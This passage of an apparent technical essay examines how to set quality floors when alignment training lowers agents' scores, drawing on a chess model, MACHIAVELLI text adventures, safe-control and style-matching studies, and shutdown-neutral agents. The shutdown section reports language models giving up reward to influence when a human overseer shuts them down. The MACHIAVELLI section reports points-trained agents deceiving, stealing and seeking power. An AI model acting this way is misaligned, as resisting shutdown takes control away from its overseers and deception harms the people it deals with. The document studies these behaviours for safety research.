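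In practice, rewarding a larger Elo loss can also penalize a variant for playing better. In one variant, the preference loss counted only the 10 to 50 percent of moves whose probability depended most on the description. This variant matched the other runs on queen trades, pawn moves and castling, but lost about 50 Elo less under the attack request. The other runs may have lost those 50 Elo unnecessarily, although the variant may also have attacked less, which the three style measures wouldn't show. Under the selection rule, the smaller gap lowered the variant's score by about two points, as much as a drop of four percentage points in queen trades would.

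Including the attack gap in the score also counts luck twice. If a run happens to score 20 Elo too high without a request, its strength signal rises and its attack gap becomes 20 points more negative, and both count in its favour. Badanin found that the two signals were correlated and calculated a score with a lower weight on the gap, but the sign stayed the same. Because the evidence was so mixed, it would have been safer to leave the attack gap out of the score and measure the attacks directly.

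### Telling sacrifices from blunders

One way to do that is to score the sacrifices separately from the other moves. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) used Stockfish to check 16 queen sacrifices by the former world champion Anatoly Karpov and found that more than 90 percent were the best move. In the chess model's games, Stockfish could calculate centipawn loss for sacrifices and for all other moves. If the extra loss after preference training came mostly from sacrifices, that would support the obedience reading. If it came from quiet moves, or from pieces left undefended far from the enemy king, the model would just be playing worse.

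The overall averages suggest that sacrifices alone can't explain the loss. Under the attack request, the average loss rose by 38 centipawns per move, or about 1,500 over a 40-move game. To account for that, the model would have to make five unsound sacrifices per game, each losing three pawns. But the averages include large losses late in games that are already hopeless, so the comparison should cover only positions where the game is still close.

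Deciding what counts as a sacrifice is harder. Stefan Pohl's EAS-Tool, which rates how aggressively chess engines play, looks for material that a player gives up and has not won back eight half-moves later. It counts sacrifices only in games that the engine won, because the record of a lost game doesn't show whether the engine gave up a piece deliberately (Pohl, 2024, *Experimental testrun of Revenge 1.0, testing my EAS-tool*).

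The tool can detect an aggressive style even in a weak engine. Revenge 1.0 scored only 18.3 percent against 15 stronger engines but ranked first for aggressiveness, with sacrifices in 31 percent of its wins, compared with 20 percent for Stockfish. The tool can also help show how much playing strength is lost to a style. In August 2026, Pohl tested a more aggressive version of the engine Patricia and found sacrifices in 57 percent of its wins, up from 51 percent, but its rating was 70 points lower.

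If a higher share of the chess model's wins included sacrifices after preference training, that would show the training had made it more willing to attack, but not why it lost its other games. Pohl also recommends at least 400 wins per engine. At 1647 Elo, the model scores about 12 percent against the same opponent, counting draws as half, so it would need at least 3,450 games to win that many.

Comparing a weak engine's evaluation of a move with a strong engine's could help identify sound sacrifices. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) trained a network to predict which moves people call brilliant. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Between two moves that a strong engine rated equally, the network was more likely to pick the one that a weaker engine rated lower. Sound sacrifices often fit this pattern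 because their benefits come too many moves later for the weaker engine to find. But both engines rate unsound sacrifices and blunders as bad, so the comparison can't distinguish between them, and those are the cases that matter most here.

Positions with a forced checkmate would be more informative, because the best move is also what the attack request asks for. A model that follows the request should find these mates at least as often as before, so if the preference-trained model missed more of them under the attack request than the supervised model did, following the request couldn't be the reason. A trainer could run this test on a few thousand puzzles without playing any games. A second set of puzzles, in which the model must defend against a threat or lose at once, would show whether the request makes it miss threats. Those results would be harder to interpret, since a user who asks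 for an attack at all costs may accept some neglect of defence.

Testing against different opponents would provide further evidence of why the chess model loses rating under the attack request. When chess masters reviewed games by the largest network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they found that it often sacrificed material for long-term gain, which worked very well against people but less well against engines. Stockfish judged one of its sacrifices unsound, but the human opponent couldn't find the precise moves needed for an advantage and blundered six moves later. By contrast, almost any opponent can take advantage of a piece left undefended for no reason. If the chess model's rating loss nearly vanished against human-like opponents, it would probably come from speculative attacks. For a product meant for people, the rating against such opponents may also be the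 better basis for a floor.

### Collapsed imitations and lucky runs

Preference training did far more damage in a separate branch of the project, which trained models to imitate individual grandmasters. The base model was rated 1890. When Badanin compared several training methods on Hikaru Nakamura's games, supervised training followed by DPO produced models rated between 1226 and 1374. That is a drop from about 35 points per hundred games against the test engine to between 1 and 3. Badanin calls these runs unstable but gives no cause. The Nakamura training set contained only about 20,000 games, compared with 26 million for the base model, so overfitting may have contributed.

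Badanin did use a quality floor for these imitations. Among the methods that stayed within 75 Elo of the base model, Badanin chose the one that best predicted Nakamura's moves. It produced the imitation described earlier, which ended 40 Elo below the base. The floor excluded a longer run of a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, because the resulting model fell to 1741 Elo. It would also have excluded the collapsed DPO model, since a few dozen games are enough to detect a loss of 500 Elo.

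Detecting smaller losses takes much longer matches. One of the style runs had an attack gap of −66 in a screening with 100 games per request, but −165 when Badanin repeated the test with 1,000. If the owner had allowed a gap of up to 100 points, the run would have passed the first test and failed the second. The error on an attack gap is about ±99 after 100 games and ±42 after 1,000, so the two measurements can easily differ by 100 by chance. Among 20 runs retested at 1,000 games, one difference of that size is unsurprising.

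The released model's lead was also partly luck. Its combined score on the five signals was 4.9 in the first 1,000 games per request, the highest of any run, but fell to 2.6 when a second, independent set was added. Its style hardly changed between the two sets, but its rating without a request dropped by 41 points, which shrank the attack gap from −167 to about −133. Its rating under the attack request stayed close to 1650 throughout, so selection did not cause the loss there.

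It is less certain that the model's strength without a style request was unchanged, because the average of 1797 includes the games that helped get this run selected. On the fresh games alone, the model is 16 Elo below the supervised one, with a 90 percent interval from −47 to +15, so it would fail a test that allows a loss of up to 25 Elo. A real loss is still unlikely, since three other preference-trained versions scored between 1790 and 1812 over 2,000 games each.

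That rating also could not identify the best run, because it varied by about 10 Elo among the 20 leading runs, less than the standard error of roughly 15 Elo in a single 1,000-game test. Badanin concludes that 1,000 games per request are enough to rank training methods and 2,000 are enough to make a final choice safely. But 2,000 games are too few for a floor with a 25 Elo margin. Based on the error of ±21 Elo, which is larger than the earlier formula gives, a model that has lost no playing strength needs about 4,500 games under each request to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

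## When better behaviour costs points: text adventures and other simulated tasks

An agent can score lower after alignment training because it has lost some of its skill at finding good actions, or because it avoids the highest-scoring play when that play breaks the rule it was taught. Either could explain the chess model's drop under the attack request. A floor on the total score doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

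### Telling lost skill from points given up

Suppose a text adventure offers 100 points, 60 in scenes where the highest-scoring action is harmless and 40 in scenes where it is theft. In the theft scenes, the highest-scoring honest action earns half as much as stealing. Before it is trained not to steal, the agent collects 90 percent of the available points in every scene. The training could produce either of these two agents.

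| | Old agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless scenes (60 available) | 54 | 54 | 45 |
| Theft scenes (40 available) | 36 | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 90 | 72 | 72 |

Both agents pass a floor of 70 and fail a floor of 75. But agent A has stopped stealing and still collects 90 percent of what honest play can earn, so it has lost no skill. Agent B still steals half the time. It also plays worse in scenes where stealing wouldn't help, and half of its 18-point loss is lost skill.

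We can tell the two agents apart by scoring only the scenes where the rule and the goal agree. Agent A still scores 54 there, while agent B has dropped to 45. A floor on this score can be strict, because obeying the rule doesn't lower the score in these scenes.

Whole playthroughs are hard to compare like this because an agent that refused to steal a key will reach later scenes without it. It's better to start both agents from the same saved positions. An agent may also become so cautious that it leaves a coin lying in the street. Even if it can still tell that taking the coin scores best, the lost points should count against the floor because the rule didn't require it to leave the coin.

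### Ethics and points in MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) consists of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes in total. The player chooses from a list of actions, and labels show which choices earn points or achievements and which are unethical. The labels cover 13 kinds of violation, including deception, stealing and killing. They also record harm to other characters' well-being and four kinds of power, such as money and social influence.

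Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games to test a way of steering an agent while it plays. They first trained one agent per game to maximize points. They also trained classifiers on other games to estimate whether an action involves a given kind of violation or power-seeking. The steered agent draws its action from a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

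π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_rule(a)

P_agent is higher for actions that the agent predicts will earn points, and P_rule is higher for actions that the classifier labels harmless. The choice of action depends only on P_agent at α = 0 and only on P_rule at α = 1. This method, called test-time policy shaping, uses no preference training and leaves the agent's parameters unchanged.

The next table gives points and achievements as percentages of the totals available in the games. Violations and power are scaled so that an agent playing at random scores 100. The "artificial conscience" is an older method that penalizes harmful actions during training.

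| Agent | Points | Achievements | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 6.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 14.0 | 162 | 164 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 106 | 103 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 8.4 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 6.5 | 95 | 88 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 13.5 | 106 | 106 |

At α = 0.5, violations fell by 62 and power by 67, while the agent lost almost half its points and 40 percent of its achievements. Mujtaba and colleagues see this as a necessary trade-off between reward and ethics. Some of the trade-off must be necessary, because a few scenes require a violation to progress or unlock an achievement.

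However, most of the loss looks like weaker play. The agent with the artificial conscience had about as few violations as the steered agent at α = 0.2, but it lost only 2 points, while the steered agent lost 10. When the researchers steered the points-trained agent towards bad behaviour at α = 0.2, it scored 19.3 points with 108 violations, almost the same as when they steered it away. Steering the agent with the conscience at α = 0.2 reduced its score from 27.7 to 18.3, but its violations only from 106 to 104.

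The formula suggests why. Suppose a scene has four harmless actions, and the agent gives the best one a probability of 97 percent, while the classifier gives each 25 percent. At α = 0.5, the agent picks the best action only 61 percent of the time, with no improvement in behaviour. Such scenes must be common, because only about one action in 200 in the classifiers' data involves killing or trespassing. Using the classifier only when it flags an action would avoid much of this loss, though the classifiers raise many false alarms.

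Steering changed the behaviour it targeted. At α = 0.8, agents steered away from deception scored 71 on deception, compared with 159 for agents steered towards it. The effect on total violations is harder to interpret because the benchmark counts them over a whole playthrough, so an agent whose game ends early has fewer chances to commit them. Results also varied so much between the ten games that the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing at α = 0.5 were not statistically significant.

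The agent's skill is still in its network, and setting α to zero restores it. But the floor should apply to the complete system, as it should for a chess model that uses search.

### Preference training for safer control

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) used preference training to make simulated robots and vehicles safer. Its twelve tasks include driving a car to a goal and making an animal-like body run under a speed limit. Each task has a reward for doing the job and a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, scaled so that values up to 1 are acceptable.

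The reference model learned by imitating high-reward recordings, whatever their cost, and it exceeded the cost limit on all twelve tasks. Preference training used 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones. DPO needs two actions for the same situation, but two recordings rarely contain exactly the same situation, so the method samples the second action from the model being trained. It labels the recorded action as preferred if the recording is safe and as rejected if the recording is unsafe. Some of these labels are wrong, since the sampled action can be safer than the recorded one. An anchor term rewards the model for giving high probability to the actions in the safe recordings.

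Verma and colleagues aim for an expected reward equal to the reference model's, with the cost below the limit. That amounts to a quality floor with a margin of zero. They report that the method cut constraint violations by more than 60 percent while maintaining the original reward, but their results support only the reduction in violations.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
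|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.94 | 0.62 | 6.34 | 0.36 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

The cost ended below the limit on every task except CarCircle, but the average reward fell by about a quarter. On ten of the twelve tasks, the new model would have failed a floor set at 90 percent of the reference model's reward.

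Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a runner that must keep to a speed limit covers less ground. The researchers also tested imitation of the safe recordings alone, preference learning without an anchor, and two methods that estimate costs explicitly, and the results help show how much. Among the methods that stayed within the cost limit, *PREFINE* earned the highest reward on nine of the twelve tasks. On CarCircle, though, another method, SafeDICE, earned a higher reward than *PREFINE* (0.62) at a lower cost (0.91), so at least part of the loss there was avoidable. On BallRun, no safe method earned more than 0.41, so the cost limit may make the drop unavoidable, or all the methods may play badly.

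The average cost of 0.36 was below the limit of 1, which also suggests that the model lost more reward than the limit required. A constrained optimizer would have let the cost rise closer to the limit to earn more reward.

Preference learning without the anchor earned a much lower average reward of 0.44. On SwimmerVelocity its reward was slightly below zero, and its cost was still 1.25. *PREFINE* earned 0.62 on the same task while staying within the cost limit, so the need to limit cost can't explain the whole loss of reward, and the unanchored model must have lost skill. In a separate test of plain DPO, reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

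### Matching a player's style

In the tasks described so far, the trainer wants the agent to do the same job with fewer violations. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, instead wanted agents to play like particular people, who may not care about the score. They tested their method, ALIGN-GAP, on three simulated running tasks and on the Atari games Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

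For the running tasks, the researchers trained stand-ins for the human players, with different weights on staying healthy, moving forward and saving effort, and recorded ten episodes of each. They then used pairs to train a reward model to score the stand-in's behaviour above the original agent's. The agent trained on a reward that shifted gradually from the task's own reward to a style reward. The style reward was the reward model's score for the agent's actions minus its score for what the original agent would have done in the same situations. The method therefore learns from preferences through a reward model rather than DPO.

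Liu and colleagues measured success by how close the agent's score on the original task came to the stand-in's. They compared ALIGN-GAP with several ways of imitating or fine-tuning on the recordings, and with an abrupt switch to the reward model's score. The next table shows scores on the original task for three styles on HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run.

| Style | Original agent | Stand-in | ALIGN-GAP | Abrupt switch |
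|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for moving forward | 103.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| No penalty for effort | 103.1 | 125.3 | 124.9 | 110.7 |
| Ten times the reward for moving forward | 103.1 | 105.3 | 104.4 | −0.1 |

Under the first style, the agent trained with ALIGN-GAP lost 99 percent of its score. That was the right result, but the agent would have failed a quality floor based on the original agent's score. Under the second style, the score rose by about a fifth.

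The third style is the one that helps detect damage, because both it and the original task reward moving forward. The agent trained with the abrupt switch scored about zero. It may have forgotten how to run, or the reward model may have represented the style badly, but a trade-off between style and score can't explain the loss. The agent trained with the gradual shift kept its score.

Some runs can be bad even when the average gap is near zero. For one style on another running task, Walker2d, the average gap was only −2.9, but its standard deviation over five training runs was 26. Runs well above the stand-in's score evidently offset others well below it.

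### Agents that are neutral about when an episode ends

The two aims hardly conflict in the experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted agents that don't resist shutdown, so they tried to train agents to have no preference about how long an episode lasts. In their main example, an agent collects coins on a small grid. The episode ends after four moves, or after eight if the agent steps on a button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in the short episode and 3 in the long one.

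They scored two properties, where p_l is the probability that the agent chooses length l:

Neutrality = −Σ p_l · log₂ p_l

Usefulness = Σ p_l · (coins collected at length l / most coins available at length l)

With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects everything available in the time it has chosen.

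Thornley and colleagues trained these agents by reward, without preference pairs. The agent played long series of episodes on the same grid, and a coin of value c earned

reward = λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here i is the current episode's position in the series, N is the number of earlier episodes with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent chose the long episode the first two times. In the third episode, choosing the long one again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 1.11. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate, and the best policy is to choose at random. Dividing by m makes the best coin worth the same at either length.

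Ten agents trained this way had an average Neutrality of 0.995 and Usefulness of 0.900, compared with 0.199 and 0.936 for ten agents trained only to collect coins. The 0.036 loss in Usefulness is small but larger than chance would explain. Given the spread between agents, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the loss is about 0.044, so the method would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05.

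Usefulness doesn't count all the lost points, though. The ordinary agents almost always take the coin worth 3, while the neutral ones take it half the time and otherwise take the coin worth 2. The neutral agents therefore collect about 2.5 per episode, a sixth less. Almost all of this loss comes from taking the less valuable coin, since the neutral agents play nearly as well in whatever time they have.

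Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this loss can grow without limit. If the long episode offered a coin worth 100, a neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time and collect 51 on average. With two lengths and evenly split choices, the agent can't lose more than half of the best possible score, but that is still a lot to give up. Thorstad doubts that the danger of agents resisting shutdown is well enough established to justify the loss.

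Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, accept that expected coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent could do well on it only by always choosing the longer episode, which is the preference they want to remove. The two measures assess different things, so an owner could set a strict floor on Usefulness and a looser one on expected coins.

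Cullen and colleagues also tested the method with neural networks on grids that the agents hadn't seen in training. With two learning algorithms, the neutral agents scored 0.742 on Usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0.667 and 0.635. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that choosing at random reduces overfitting. The neutral agents scored only about 0.75 to 0.77 on Neutrality. A three-billion-parameter language model came closer to the optimum on multiple-choice versions of the task, scoring 1.000 on Usefulness and 0.966 on Neutrality. The coins in its test were close in value, so it lost only about 9 percent of the total by choosing the short episode 56 percent of the time.

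A model that scores high on both measures may still try to influence its own shutdown. In another test, the language model could influence a human overseer if it accepted a lower reward for its chosen length. It did so in 47 percent of cases, while a model trained on ordinary rewards did so in 91 percent. A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports smaller reductions, of 5 to 20 percentage points, when four language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

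### How strict the floor can be

The next table shows how much of the original score each agent kept.

| Agent and measure | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Neutral grid agent, Usefulness | 96 |
| Artificial conscience, game points | 93 |
| Neutral grid agent, coins | 83 |
| *PREFINE*, average reward | 74 |
| Steered text-adventure agent at α = 0.5, game points | 53 |
| ALIGN-GAP, HalfCheetah with no reward for moving forward | 1 |

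A floor of 90 percent would accept the first two and reject the rest, including the last, which did what its trainers wanted. No single percentage suits all of these tasks, and even within *PREFINE* the share of performance kept ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

A better starting point for the floor is the highest score any agent has reached while keeping to the rule. In the text adventures, the agent with the artificial conscience scored 27.7 at a violation level of 106. An owner who accepts that violation level could set the floor at 26, which would reject every steered agent in the table.

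If no good rule-abiding agent exists, the trainer can train one with a heavy penalty for violations and measure its score. MACHIAVELLI's "oracle" agent, which uses the true labels to avoid violations, isn't a substitute, because it does not choose its actions to earn points and so scores only 13.1.

A floor on the old score is no use for a style that changes the goal. The chess model can play without a style request, so its owner can still check the original skill. An agent trained fully into one style can't be checked this way, so its floor has to cover the abilities that the style still needs, such as staying upright.
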